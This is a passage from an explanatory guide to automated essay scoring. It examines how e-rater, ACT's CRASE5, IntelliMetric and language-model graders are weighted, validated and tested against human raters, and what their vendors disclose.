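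Attali and Burstein went further with a program that lets users choose the weights and set the scoring standard from a few sample essays. GRE test developers used it to build a model for the issue essay from five samples. This makes the choice of weights open to inspection, but someone also has to justify that choice.

The fixed weights in the comparison, though, were averages of the fitted weights across the ten programs, not anyone's judgment of good writing. The comparison shows that borrowed statistical weights work well, but it leaves open whether weights chosen by writing teachers would.

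### When writing experts set the weights

For *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, Ben-Simon and Bennett recruited ten teachers, state education officials and academics and divided them into two committees to set weights for scoring essays. The essays came from 1,255 eighth graders who had each written one informative and one persuasive essay in an online test for the National Assessment of Educational Progress. The study used an intermediate version of e-rater with 12 features, including essay length as a separate feature. The statistical model gave length a fixed weight of 30%, a common default at the time.

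The experts first divided 100 points among five broad dimensions, without knowing how e-rater measured them. Then they learned what the features were and revised their weights. Committee 1 also saw the statistical weights before its final revision, and Committee 2 never did. These are the percentages for the informative essay:

| Dimension | Committee 1, first | Committee 2, first | Committee 1, final | Committee 2, final | Statistical model |
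|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 13 | 16 | 25 | 23 | 43 |
| Organization and development | 37 | 36 | 24 | 29 | 14 |
| Prompt vocabulary | 28 | 35 | 19 | 40 | 6 |
| Word complexity | 11 | 9 | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| Essay length | 11 | 4 | 19 | 2 | 30 |

The committees' first weights were close to each other and far from the statistical ones. Both committees gave nearly two-thirds or more of the score to organization, development and prompt vocabulary, compared with 20% in the regression. These weights are averages, though, and individual experts differed widely. Within Committee 2, weights for organization and development ranged from 0 to 50.

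Both committees cut organization and development once they saw how the engine measured them. They thought that the five-paragraph model was too narrow, that harder words are not necessarily better, and that the engine missed personal voice, figurative language and awareness of the audience. They also pointed out that the scoring rubrics did not include length.

Ben-Simon and Bennett then scored 1,005 other students' essays with the first e-rater, with version 2 under the statistical weights, and with version 2 under each committee's weights. They compared each set of scores with the first human rater's scores and with the number of words. Each cell below gives the informative essay first and the persuasive essay second:

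| Scores | Correlation with first rater | Correlation with essay length |
|---|---|---|
| First human rater | | .57, .66 |
| First e-rater | .66, .69 | .74, .81 |
| Version 2, statistical weights | .67, .72 | .81, .84 |
| Version 2, Committee 1 | .66, .73 | .87, .87 |
| Version 2, Committee 2 | .59, .68 | .73, .76 |

Scores based on Committee 1's weights correlated with the rater's scores about as well as those based on the statistical weights, but exact agreement was 3 to 7 percentage points lower. Committee 2's weights did worse on both measures, with exact agreement 6 to 14 points lower. Every version's correlation with the rater was well below the correlation between two human raters, which was .78 on the informative essay and .87 on the persuasive one.

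Committee 1 cut the weight of essay length from 30% to 19%, but its scores became more closely related to length. Ben-Simon and Bennett attribute this to the committee raising the weights of organization and development, which together largely duplicate length. A testing official who looked only at the weight for length would have wrongly concluded that the scores had become less closely related to it.

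The researchers also picked 60 essays per committee and prompt on which the engine, using that committee's weights, differed sharply from the rater. They sent the experts both scores without saying which was which. In three of the four sets, the experts' verdicts followed the human score much more closely. For Committee 2 on the informative essay, the verdicts correlated at .80 with the rater's scores and .28 with the engine's. Because these essays were chosen for disagreement, the engine's figures are a poor guide to its ordinary performance, but they do show which score was usually right when the two differed. The experts mainly cited content and organization. In some cases where they sided with the rater, the student had merely restated the prompt and the engine had scored the essay higher than the rater had.

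Bennett and Ben-Simon's fuller report recommended starting from statistical weights and adjusting them only somewhat, which is sensible if the goal is to match raters. But the experts complained mostly about the features, and changing the weights cannot make an engine respond to a writer's voice or an irrelevant argument if none of its features measure them.

### What ETS publishes now

Even at its most open, ETS published the e-rater formula but did not release what an outsider would need to run it. The code is closed, as are the body of edited text used for the error detector, the hand-labeled essays used for the organization feature, and the scored essays used for the word lists. An outsider who had an essay's ten feature values, the current weights and the scaling figures could calculate its score, but could not compute the feature values from the essay itself without the code.

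ETS's *e-rater® Scoring Engine* page lists the current features by type: vocabulary-based content analysis, word complexity, the proportions of errors and style comments, organization and development, and a newer one that rewards idiomatic phrasing. ETS says there that each feature may have sub-features, which it does not list, and that a model can be generic or tailored to one prompt. In a leaflet for customers, ETS also mentions discourse coherence and sentence variety. Neither document gives a formula or any weights. On another web page, ETS says the model, with its weights, is "stored offline in a database". ETS's *The e-rater® Engine Publications*, a reading list with a 2022 copyright date, lists nothing published after 2006.

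Weights sometimes appear in secondary sources. *How does the TOEFL e-rater Work?*, from the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources, gives a list of TOEFL weights from 2010, with organization at 32% and development at 29%. These two features, which together track length, made up about three-fifths of the engine's score. The list is approximate, since its entries add up to 103%, and according to the site, ETS has added features since.

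The GRE still averages the human and e-rater scores when they are close, but PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* gives no numerical threshold for agreement. The research by Rupp and Bridgeman that supported combining the scores was on a section with two essays. According to Open Exam Prep, the GRE has had only the issue essay since September 2023, so there is no longer a second essay to offset a bad score. ETS's e-rater page still described the engine's use on both GRE essays and on two TOEFL tasks that no longer exist.

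Anyone can buy e-rater scores on two essays for US$20 through ETS's *ScoreItNow!™ Online Writing Practice Service for the GRE® General Test*. A buyer could compare the scores of a padded essay and a concise one, but a single comparison would not establish whether padding generally raises e-rater scores.

ETS publishes more about the scoring features for the TOEFL than for the GRE, but nothing about how it calculates scores from them. *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists examples of features alongside the parts of the rubric they relate to. For the email task, the engine scores content partly on the number of sentences, discourse coherence and similarity to the question. For politeness, it uses features such as modal verbs ("could", "might") and hedge words. The manual does not call the engine e-rater. Some of the features resemble e-rater's, but that does not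 establish that the two are the same program.

Ren (2026), in *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS*, credits ETS with disclosing what the engine measures but objects that the content features are superficial. A test-taker could raise them by writing a longer, loosely related email with stock connecting phrases. The comparison appears on the website of IELTS, which competes with the TOEFL and so has an interest in the criticism. Still, anyone can check the criticism against the manual, and it is fair, though limited, because sentence count is a measure of length. Without the weights, nobody outside ETS can tell how much padding would raise a score, or whether the measures of coherence and similarity to the question would offset the gain.

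Ren also reasonably finds the role of human raters unclear. Manna and colleagues write that people score responses when the engine's confidence is low and that certified raters regularly review a random sample. A few paragraphs later, they write that more than one rater scores each test-taker's responses. According to a separate ETS document quoted by TOEFL Resources, AI manages "most of the scoring" while people review a sample. Students cannot tell from these statements whether a person read the email they wrote for the test.

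## Reading a vendor's technical report: CRASE

ETS published e-rater's formula, but most buyers get only a technical report, in which a vendor's own researchers describe how they built an engine and how closely its scores match human ones. ACT's January 2026 report on CRASE5, the current version of its engine, is a good one to learn on, because Wood and colleagues give their sample sizes, their method for setting cut points and separate results for every prompt. A reader can put these questions to it, or to any other vendor's report:

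1. Which version of the engine does the report cover, and does the vendor still use the engine in the same way?
2. What are the features, and how much does each one affect the score?
3. How does the model turn features into a number, and how does that number become a score point?
4. Who wrote the training essays, when, and for which test?
5. Who scored those essays, and how often did two raters agree?
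6. Which essays did the researchers leave out?
7. Were the validation essays new to the developers as well as to the engine?
8. Are there separate results for each prompt, score point and group of students?
9. Do the figures add up, and do they match the vendor's other documents?

### Which engine, and for what use

CRASE dates from 2007 and was first used to score a US state's end-of-year tests. *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, an Australian study of the engine by Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz, identifies Pacific Metrics as its provider at the time. ACT's own documents disagree about when ACT took over CRASE. Its CRASE page gives 2017, while the description of ACTNext's *Explaining the Grade*, an ACT podcast, dates the purchase of Pacific Metrics to 2014. In the validity argument for its confidence scores, ACT says it created the engine in 2007, before either date.

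CRASE+, the fourth major version, became one of the two raters on ACT writing in 2022. CRASE5 replaced it in September 2025, four months before the technical report came out. ACT wanted the new version to detect off-topic and disturbing essays and to give a confidence estimate with its scores. But the report's main purpose is to repeat the CRASE+ studies and show that the new models perform as well as the old ones.

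It also predates the April 2026 change in National testing. In January, Wood and colleagues still wrote that every essay would be scored by at least one person.

### Thirty-nine features, four scores

CRASE5 reduces each essay to the same 39 numbers whether it is scoring ideas, development, organization or language use. ACT fits a separate model for each domain, so an essay's organization and language use scores can differ only because the two models use those numbers differently.

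ACT states that English language arts experts chose the features to fit established writing rubrics. Wood (2023), in *CRASE® Essay Scoring Model Performance Based on Proof-of-Concept and Operational Engine Trainings*, adds that the team designed the set to work across many customers' rubrics and grade levels, and that CRASE has scored answers from students as young as fourth grade. Only the model, trained on ACT essays, is therefore specific to ACT. A general set of features saves the vendor work, but a buyer should ask which of the 39 can be used to distinguish a strong argument from a weak one.

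Using the same features to score several domains may also make the domain scores less distinct. Lazendic and colleagues found that CRASE's scores on ten marking criteria correlated more closely with one another than human markers' scores did. They thought this was understandable because CRASE used the same features to score all ten.

### How the model learns

ACT's scoring model is a gradient-boosted regression, which builds a prediction from many small corrections. It typically starts by predicting the average human score for every essay. It then grows a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features, that groups essays with similar prediction errors. The model adds a fraction of each group's average error to that group's predictions, then grows another tree for the errors that remain. A finished model may add up hundreds of trees.

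Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts by predicting the average score, 3.5, for every essay. The first tree picks out essays whose vocabulary is more varied than a certain level and whose average sentence is longer than 14 words. On average, these essays scored 0.8 points higher than predicted. The model adds a tenth of that to their prediction, making it 3.58, and the next tree predicts the remaining error.

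This method can learn patterns that a weighted sum misses, such as longer sentences raising a score only up to a point, or only when the spelling is good. However, it doesn't produce a short list of weights like e-rater's, and the same feature may raise one essay's score and lower another's. A vendor can still rank the features by influence or plot how the average prediction changes as one feature rises. It can also prevent a feature from raising some scores and lowering others, as Measurement Incorporated did in the classroom version of Project Essay Grade.

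ACT's account omits a step. Wood and colleagues fitted the models to the 2–12 score of record, but the predictions run from about 1 to 6. They presumably halved the scores of record, since they later double the predictions to compare the two. If so, the engine learned to predict the average of two raters' scores for nearly every essay, and that average is more reliable than either rater's score alone.

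### What the cut points do

ACT sets the cut points so that the machine's scores on the training essays have the same distribution as Rater 1's. For example, if Rater 1 gave ten essays one 2, three 3s, four 4s and two 5s, the lowest prediction becomes a 2, the next three become 3s, the next four become 4s and the top two become 5s.

| Essay | Prediction | Ordinary rounding | Score with cut points | Rater 1 |
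|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2.9 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3.2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 3.4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| F | 3.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| G | 3.7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| H | 3.9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I | 4.2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| J | 4.4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The cut points give the engine the same number of 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s as the rater and the same average, 3.7. But the two agree on only four of the ten essays (C, F, H and J). Ordinary rounding produces no 5s and a lower average, 3.4, yet it agrees with the rater on five essays. Shuffling the engine's scores at random among the ten students would still leave its distribution identical to the rater's.

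The researchers carried the cut points over from the training essays, so CRASE5's score distribution would not automatically match Rater 1's on the validation essays. CRASE5 gave a 5 for ideas and analysis to 10.6% of the validation essays and Rater 1 gave one to 12.6%, a difference of about 100 essays. This small difference shows that the cut points also worked on new prompts. On individual essays, CRASE5 matched Rater 1 slightly more often than Rater 2 did.

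Wood and colleagues also set cut points for the 2–12 scale, for use in further research. When two people score an essay, a 7 usually means that one gave it a 3 and the other a 4. A 7 from an engine means only that its prediction fell within a band that ACT chose to make 7s about as common as they are with two human raters.

### The essays behind the results

Testing the engine on prompts that were not in its training data is stricter than testing it on held-out essays from the same prompts, and it is the right test for a generic model. However, the essays were spread very unevenly across the 11 validation prompts. Two prompts supplied 3,065 of the 5,128 essays (60%), while the smallest supplied 69. Overall figures therefore mostly reflect the engine's performance on those two prompts. On three prompts, each with fewer than 200 essays, the engine's average score differed from Rater 1's by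 more than ACT's standard allows.

All the essays came from online tests taken during the pandemic: International tests in September and October 2020, and State and District tests in spring 2021. Students who take the ACT now have had different schooling and, since late 2022, have been able to learn from chatbots. The report does not show that a model fitted to the older essays scores newer ones equally well.

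None of the essays came from National testing, the only program in which CRASE now scores some essays alone. National scores also vary less. The *ACT Technical Manual* (ACT, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.41 for National language-use scores on the 2–12 scale, compared with 1.8 in the validation sample. Correlation and quadratic weighted kappa tend to be lower when scores are closer together, so the published figures may be too high for National testing.

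Very good essays were also scarce. By Wood's rule of thumb, a reliable model needs at least 100 to 200 essays at each score point. Rater 1 gave a 6 for development to 0.5% of the validation essays. If the training essays had a similar share of 6s, the model had about 44 of them to learn from.

The researchers left out essays that human raters had given a condition code. These made up less than 1% of the total, so including them would hardly change the average agreement. But the agreement figures describe only essays that people had already judged scorable, while in live testing the engine has to identify unscorable essays itself.

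The reuse of the validation sample most deserves scrutiny. ACT had already tested CRASE+ on these essays before 2023, so although they were new to the CRASE5 models, the developers had seen how the previous version performed on them. Repeatedly revising an engine and checking it against the same essays can make it work better on those essays than on others. The effect here is probably small, because ACT trained CRASE5 in the same way as CRASE+. Still, Wood and colleagues showed an improvement, from thirteen excessive gaps between average scores with CRASE+ to ten with CRASE5, only on essays ACT had already used for testing.

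ACT could have used newer essays. By January 2026, CRASE had been scoring essays alongside human raters for more than three years, so ACT must have had many with at least one human score. To compare the engine with a pair of raters, ACT would have had to pay for a second human score on a sample of them, a modest cost for a national test.

### Gaps and slips

These items are missing from the January 2026 report:

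- **Names and definitions of the 39 features.** ACT's CRASE page gives two examples, and Wood describes the set without listing it.
- **The influence of each feature on each of the four scores.**
- **The model's settings**, such as the number and size of the trees, and whether ACT prevented a good feature from lowering a score.
- **A table of human scores against engine scores.** It would show, for instance, how many of the essays that a rater gave a 3 received a 4 from the engine, which matters when a pass mark falls between them.
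- **Error rates for the checks that detect off-topic, disturbing or unreadable essays.**
- **The correlation between the engine's scores and the number of words.**

Some missing information is in other documents. The manual explains how ACT monitors its raters, for example by including essays with known scores in their work and having supervisors reread scored essays. But the manual describes current practice, and the training scores date from 2020 and 2021. For the makeup of the two samples, Wood and colleagues refer readers to ACT's 36-page report on CRASE+ (ACT, 2023). A buyer should get both reports and check the 2023 one for the missing items before asking ACT for them.

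ACT's own researchers have argued for more openness about features. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) draws ten standards from 16 earlier sources. One is that vendors should describe an engine well enough for people to understand how it works and whether it covers the construct, and the paper calls information about features crucial to that judgment. The CRASE5 report recommends these standards and meets the one on accuracy in detail, but it includes very little about features. Even a short list of feature types, like the one ETS gives for e-rater, would be an improvement.

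The report's arithmetic is worth checking. For ideas and analysis, the shares of essays on which Rater 1 and CRASE5 agreed exactly, differed by one point or differed by more add up to 101.0%. The subgroup table for the same essays shows that the one-point share should be 28.5%, not 29.5%. That error is harmless, but there is a larger discrepancy in the amount of training data. ACT says on its CRASE page that the engine was trained on "tens of thousands" of ACT essays, while the report lists 8,862 for training and about 14,000 in all. If ACT has since trained the engine on more essays, the report describes a different model from the one in use.

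### Differential feature functioning

ACT's CRASE page also mentions a fairness check called differential feature functioning, which checks whether a feature differs between two groups of students who write equally well. For example, if human raters gave a set of boys' and girls' essays a 4, but the girls' essays have longer sentences on average, an engine that rewards long sentences may score the boys too low. *Differential Feature Functioning in Automated Essay Scoring*, a 2017 chapter by Zhang, Dorans and colleagues at ETS, had already discussed the method in connection with e-rater.

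ACT says that it used the technique to check whether CRASE's features behaved consistently across groups, and that all its analyses so far have found only minimal differences. The January 2026 report contains no results from this check, but it includes a comparison of human and engine scores by gender, Hispanic status and race, which found few gaps above ACT's limits. That comparison can miss differences that a feature-by-feature check would find, because a feature that favors one group may cancel out another that works against it. The two might no longer cancel out on a new prompt or after ACT refits the model.

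It is also unclear which version ACT checked. An earlier edition of the page, about CRASE+, made the claim in the same words, so the analysis may predate CRASE5. A buyer should ask ACT for the results, the date and the list of features together, since a finding that a feature behaves differently for boys and girls is of little use to someone who does not know what the feature is.

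## Judging an engine with no public feature list: IntelliMetric and neural engines

ACT does not publish CRASE's feature list but describes the rest of its method in enough detail for an outsider to criticize. Vantage Learning, which makes IntelliMetric, treats the details of its engine as a trade secret, so outsiders must judge it mainly from essays and the scores they received. The same is true of neural engines, because even their developers have no list of features to publish.

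Without a public feature list, outsiders can still use essays and their scores to measure how often an engine matches human raters. If they can submit their own essays, they can also test how changing one thing in an essay affects the score. Neither method can show which features produced a score.

### What Vantage specifies and what it asserts

Vantage Learning's 20-page white paper, *How IntelliMetric Works* (2018), explains the scoring procedure fairly clearly. Raters score a set of essays on one prompt. The engine parses each essay, marking parts of speech and sentence structure, and converts the results into numbers. Several mathematical models, which Vantage calls "virtual judges", learn to predict the raters' scores from those numbers. For a new essay, each model predicts a score, and a further formula combines the predictions.

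Vantage also says it prefers to train on more than 300 essays, scored by two or more raters, with at least 15 essays at each end of a six-point scale, though it has built models from as few as 50 essays. A buyer can use these figures to ask, for instance, how many top-scoring essays went into the model for a particular prompt.

Vantage says IntelliMetric uses more than 400 features, which it sorts into five categories: focus and unity, development and elaboration, organization and structure, sentence structure, and mechanics and conventions. McCann Associates, a Vantage division, also lists five domains, but replaces sentence structure with "Language Use and Style". Neither description defines any of the features or gives their weights. The category names alone reveal little about what the engine measures. E-rater's "development" feature, for example, is based on length.

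The reported number of features also varies. A 2004 Vantage paper put it above 500. The Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), which owns the GMAT, used IntelliMetric from 2006, but its *How to Use the Analytical Writing Assessment score on the GMAT Exam* gives a figure of "more than 50" for an unnamed engine. That figure may be left over from e-rater, which scored the test before IntelliMetric did.

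Patents could supply some of the missing detail, because a patent has to describe its invention publicly. Vantage calls its language-processing engine patented and mentions several patented techniques, but the white paper gives no patent numbers. Vantage says the patented engine analyzes text and that it has also used the engine for grammar checking and document search, but it calls the formula that merges the judges' scores "proprietary". The patents would therefore probably explain how IntelliMetric parses a sentence, but not how it scores an essay.

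Vantage offers no evidence for other claims in the white paper. It says IntelliMetric follows a "brain-based" model of understanding, but every step it describes (extracting numbers, fitting models to human scores, combining the predictions) is ordinary statistical practice, and none depends on a theory of the brain. Vantage also calls it somewhat misguided to ask what the engine looks at, and compares the question to asking which features make a door a door. IntelliMetric, like CRASE, has no single weight for each feature, but Vantage could still name the features and rank them by influence.

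Vantage writes that an essay that gets a 1 today will get a 1 "ad infinitum", but also that it updates the engine when an update would make it significantly more accurate. These statements contradict each other, because the first can hold only until the next update.

Vantage also claims that IntelliMetric outperforms human scorers. It says that on an eighth-grade test, IntelliMetric agreed with experts about 98% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 96% of the time. Percentages that high almost certainly count scores one point apart as agreement. The white paper mentions more than 200 studies, but its reference list includes only a few.

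### The GMAT evaluation

The most useful evidence comes from a customer, GMAC, which wanted to check IntelliMetric before approving it. GMAC was about to hand the GMAT's development and scoring to ACT, whose bid included the engine. *An Evaluation of IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System* (Rudner, Garcia and Welch, 2005) reported the results. Rudner and Garcia worked for GMAC and Welch for ACT, so all three belonged to organizations with a stake in the contract. They published a peer-reviewed version, *An Evaluation of the IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System*, in 2006.

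The first investigation used six prompts, three for the issue task and three for the argument task. For each prompt, Vantage received about 270 scored essays for training and 500 others without scores, so it could not see the ratings it was trying to match. The "more than 750 responses" per prompt in the 2006 abstract includes the training essays.

The researchers compared IntelliMetric with two deliberately simple scorers. One drew scores at random, in the proportions in which GMAT essays usually received them. The other was a Bayesian program that learns how often each word appears in essays at each score point, then calculates:

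P(score | essay) ∝ P(score) × P(word 1 present or absent | score) × P(word 2 present or absent | score) × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The program does this for every score point and assigns the one with the highest result. As an invented example, if "assumption" appears in 60% of the essays that got a 5 and 20% of those that got a 2, finding the word in a new essay triples the odds of a 5 relative to a 2.

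These are the averages over the six prompts, calculated from the published figures for each one:

| Scorer compared with a human rating | Exact agreement | Exact plus adjacent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 58% | 96% | .83 |
| IntelliMetric | 57% | 97% | .83 |
| Bayesian word program | 29% | 73% | .46 |
| Random draws | 28% | 72% | about 0 |

IntelliMetric's exact plus adjacent agreement ranged from 96% to 98% across the prompts, and the human raters' from 94% to 98%. Even the random scorer, which never opened the essays, came within a point of the rater nearly three-quarters of the time. (The text of the report gives the random scorer 54% to 57% and a correlation of .14. The table is more believable on the correlation, because random draws should produce one close to zero.)

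The Bayesian program was a weak baseline. The researchers say such programs typically train on at least 1,000 essays, but this one had about 270. Its average scores were also half a point to nearly a full point too high, which would have lowered its agreement even where it ranked essays sensibly. Rudner and colleagues call the method "simple word counts", but it scores essays by which words they contain, not how many. A scorer that used only essay length would have been a harder test.

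### What the 101-prompt tables show

The second investigation covered all 101 prompts then in use, with 400 training essays and 100 test essays per prompt. The figures come from a demonstration that Vantage presented to ACT and GMAC. Exact agreement averaged 58%, exact plus adjacent agreement ranged from 92% to 100%, and the correlation averaged .83.

These averages are close to those of the first investigation, but there are no figures for a second human rater or a simple scorer to compare them with. On one argument prompt, IntelliMetric matched the rater exactly on 42% of the essays. Without a second rater's figure, it is unclear whether the model was poor or the prompt was hard to score. Chance also matters with samples this small. If the true rate is 58%, a sample of 100 essays can easily give anything from 48% to 68%.

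Because the researchers printed the results for every prompt, a reader can check the summary against them. Four things stand out:

1. The summary averages for the two kinds of essay are the wrong way round. They give exact agreement as 60% for argument prompts and 55% for issue prompts, while the rows average 55% for argument and 60% for issue.
2. The researchers used an index that takes the share of exact matches and subtracts twice the share of essays on which the scores differ by two points or more. They describe values above .40 as generally acceptable. Ten of the 49 argument prompts fall below .40, and none of the 52 issue prompts do.
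3. IntelliMetric's scores were less spread out than the raters' on 99 of the 101 prompts. This usually means that an engine scores the best essays too low and the worst too high.
4. IntelliMetric's average was below the raters' on 74 prompts, above it on 19 and equal on eight.

The last point complicates the researchers' conclusion about bias. In the first investigation, IntelliMetric had scored slightly high on all six prompts. Rudner and colleagues concluded from the second, where differences went in both directions, that there was no systematic bias. But most of those differences were downward, and an unbiased engine would not normally produce a 74 to 19 split. The differences averaged only about 0.06 points, so few students would have noticed them.

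### What the study could not test

The researchers acknowledged that when a person and the engine disagree, "one never knows if the human or computer is more accurate". They had only two or three ratings per essay and no outside measure of writing to show which score was more accurate.

Across 277 validity studies, the GMAT's writing score had an average correlation of .18 with success in business programs, compared with .32 for the verbal score and .33 for the quantitative score. IntelliMetric imitated the writing score well, but that score was a fairly weak predictor of success.

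The study also provides little evidence about IntelliMetric as a sole scorer. GMAC paired its rating with a human rater's and added a third from an expert reader if the two differed by more than a point. The researchers did not consider off-topic essays a serious problem because the human rater would catch them. That conclusion doesn't apply to a college that uses the engine alone for placement.

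The GMAT no longer has an essay. GMAC dropped the issue task in June 2012, leaving only the argument task, on which IntelliMetric had matched raters less well. GMAC's *GMAT Focus Edition* (2023) announced a new version of the test without the writing section, and GMAC (2024) gives January 31, 2024 as the last date for the old version.

GMAC now offers a separate 30-minute essay, the Business Writing Assessment, as a pilot for the 2025 and 2026 admission cycles. According to *The Lowdown On The New Business Writing Assessment*, only Harvard Business School required it, from applicants it had invited to interview based on a GMAT score. The page lists a standardized rubric and a paid rescoring option, but does not state whether people or software score the essays.

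### Engines with no list to disclose

Vantage could publish IntelliMetric's features, but a neural engine has no comparable list to publish. Its developers usually start with a language model, a program that has learned patterns in text by predicting words across a huge collection of documents. The model converts each word of an essay into a long row of numbers, adjusts those numbers repeatedly based on the surrounding words, and condenses them into a score. During training on scored essays, software adjusts the model's internal weights to bring its predictions closer to the raters' scores. Even a small model has tens of millions of these weights, none with a name like "spelling errors", while e-rater's published formula has ten.

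A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, can also score an essay from a rubric and instructions, without any training on scored essays. No More Marking, a British company that assesses schoolchildren's writing, says it gives the model criteria and asks which of two pieces is better, then combines many such judgments, some by people and most by AI, into a scale.

Vendors of these graders can still disclose a lot. A buyer should ask for:

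- the name and exact version of the model
- the full instructions and rubric it receives
- any sample essays included with them
- how many times it scores each essay
- how the vendor converts its answers into reported scores

Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, describes current AI models as "black boxes" whose outputs even experts struggle to explain. Its *Principles of AI use in marking* does not allow AI to be the sole means of deciding a student's mark.

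### What one company's evidence supports

Chris Wheadon runs No More Marking and Daisy Christodoulou runs its education side, so they are selling the service they evaluate. They are more candid than most vendors about the gaps in their evidence. In their April 2026 article, they report that two people comparing a pair of creative pieces pick the same one about 85% of the time, and that their AI judges agree with people 82% to 83% of the time. Two judges choosing at random would agree half the time. Agreement also depends on how different the paired pieces are, because almost anyone can tell a very good essay from a very bad one.

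The paper also reports two other kinds of evidence. The AI's scores for the same children are about as consistent from one session to the next as human scores, and they follow the growth curve that earlier research would predict, rising quickly at first and then more slowly. This evidence is better than agreement alone because it draws on more than raters' opinions of the same essays. But a program that only counted words might pass both tests, since a child who writes a lot this term will probably do so next term, and older children usually write more. The paper uses a length-counting AI as its example of a scorer that is reliable but meaningless.

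Christodoulou also reviews the largest disagreements between people and the AI, and finds that most come from a person pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. This is good evidence about those essays, but it can't reveal mistakes that people and the AI share, because those never appear as disagreements. She also can't think of a way to cheat the AI judges, but coming from a seller, that is weak evidence that none exists. The authors list tests with deliberately deceptive essays as work still to do, and they have not yet compared the AI's scores with outside tests of reading or mathematics.

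Outside researchers sometimes get less favorable results with other systems. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that AI models put university essays in the same broad grade band as human examiners only 35% to 65% of the time. The models undervalued the best work and overvalued the worst, and IntelliMetric's narrower spread of scores suggests that it does the same. The models also gave higher marks for length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity, even where these had little to do with academic quality. The researchers found this without access to the models' internals, by measuring the essays and checking which measurements correlated with the AI's marks. The method is limited because good essays often have these properties too, so a link between length and marks is suspicious only if it is stronger than for human examiners.

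### Changing one thing and rescoring

A more direct approach is to take an essay, change one property, and score both versions. Nothing else differs, so any difference in score comes from the change. A thorough test includes changes that should affect the score, such as replacing a relevant example with an irrelevant one of the same length, and changes that shouldn't, such as rewording a sentence without altering its meaning. Vantage claims that IntelliMetric recognizes two differently worded sentences about a computer repair as related. Anyone with an account on a program that uses the engine could test whether such rewording changes a score.

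*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to two families of open models, LLaMA and Qwen, with answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing. These are the average drops in score for the essays:

| Change to the essay | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal style | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics, the same informal style lowered the scores of LLaMA's answers by only 0.35 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and grammar errors did not lower them at all. The models clearly react to style in essays, but whether this is a bias depends on the rubric. Many essay rubrics require standard written English, and a human rater would also take off points for an informal style. To test for bias, researchers can have raters score both versions of an essay without knowing which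 is the original, then compare the raters' average drop with the engine's. If the raters take off half a point and the engine takes off two, the engine is too harsh.

*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), which tests a language-model system for scoring skills such as collaboration, cites earlier research in which one irrelevant change moved a neural engine's scores by an average of 0.93 on a scale of 1 to 6. A shift that large could turn many passes into failures on a graduation test.

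With a language model, a tester can change the instructions as well as the essay. Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, graded a computer vision exam taken by 570 students with 171 combinations of models and instructions. The best combination was off by an average of 1.64 points out of 35, while two human graders differed from each other by 2.61. This somewhat overstates the AI's accuracy, because the best combination was picked after seeing the results. More importantly, a single sentence, "never give partial credit", made two of the three models they examined stop grading altogether. Short exam answers are not essays, but a buyer of an essay grader has the same reason to ask for the instructions, since agreement figures from before the vendor rewrote them were measured on a different grader.

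*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) lists position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears, among the known weaknesses of language-model judges. Presenting each pair in both orders would expose this bias in pairwise judging.

### When the model changes

Test results apply only to the version tested, and vendors that rent a model from another company may not control when it changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a preregistered audit in which upgrading to a newer version of the same model shifted scores by as much as 13% of the scale. Another version became unavailable partway through the study. Two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores gave the same essays scores up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, a difference that a published correlation would not show.

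The audit also tested remedies. Adjusting the grader to match human scores on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that this kind of adjustment can remove. Rescoring the same 20 essays at intervals caught four of the five shifts between versions, and 20 essays are few enough that a school district could do this itself. Averaging several scores from the same model made the result more stable but no more accurate.

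Both this kind of audit and one-off tests by outsiders rely on public collections of scored essays. In *Popular AI essay graders often disagree with humans, and each other*, the tester ran 100 student essays from the PERSUADE 2.0 collection through the grading tools in Grammarly and Writable. Each tool gave a wide range of scores to essays with the same human score. Anyone could repeat the experiment, but a language model may have been trained on public essays and even their scores. New essays from the students who will take the test are a better sample.

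### Looking for the words that mattered

Attribution methods estimate which parts of an essay affected its score. The simplest one deletes each sentence in turn, rescores the essay and records the change. Others use the model's weights to calculate how much the score would change if the numbers representing each word were slightly different. The result is usually a copy of the essay with the influential words shaded.

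Shading can expose an obvious fault, such as a score that depends heavily on the student's name, but it is less useful for ordinary essays. If "however" is shaded, the engine may have rewarded the contrast between two ideas, or just the word wherever it appears. Deleting a sentence can also make the next one confusing, so the tester ends up measuring the effect of that confusion. And if a student makes the same point twice, deleting either sentence may change nothing, which makes the point look unimportant.

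A language model writes an explanation of its score the way it writes any other text, so a plausible explanation that cites the rubric doesn't prove that the rubric determined the score. *Inside the Scorer* (October 2026) examines the internal workings of 25 base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to follow instructions, for evidence that the rubric controls the score. This method requires access to a model's weights, which a school that buys a commercial grader won't have. A vendor that rents its model from another company won't have them either.

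## Comparing the engine's scores with human scores

Readers need to know how good the human raters' scores are to interpret a vendor's agreement figures, because engines are trained and tested on the same kind of scores.

### How good the human scores are

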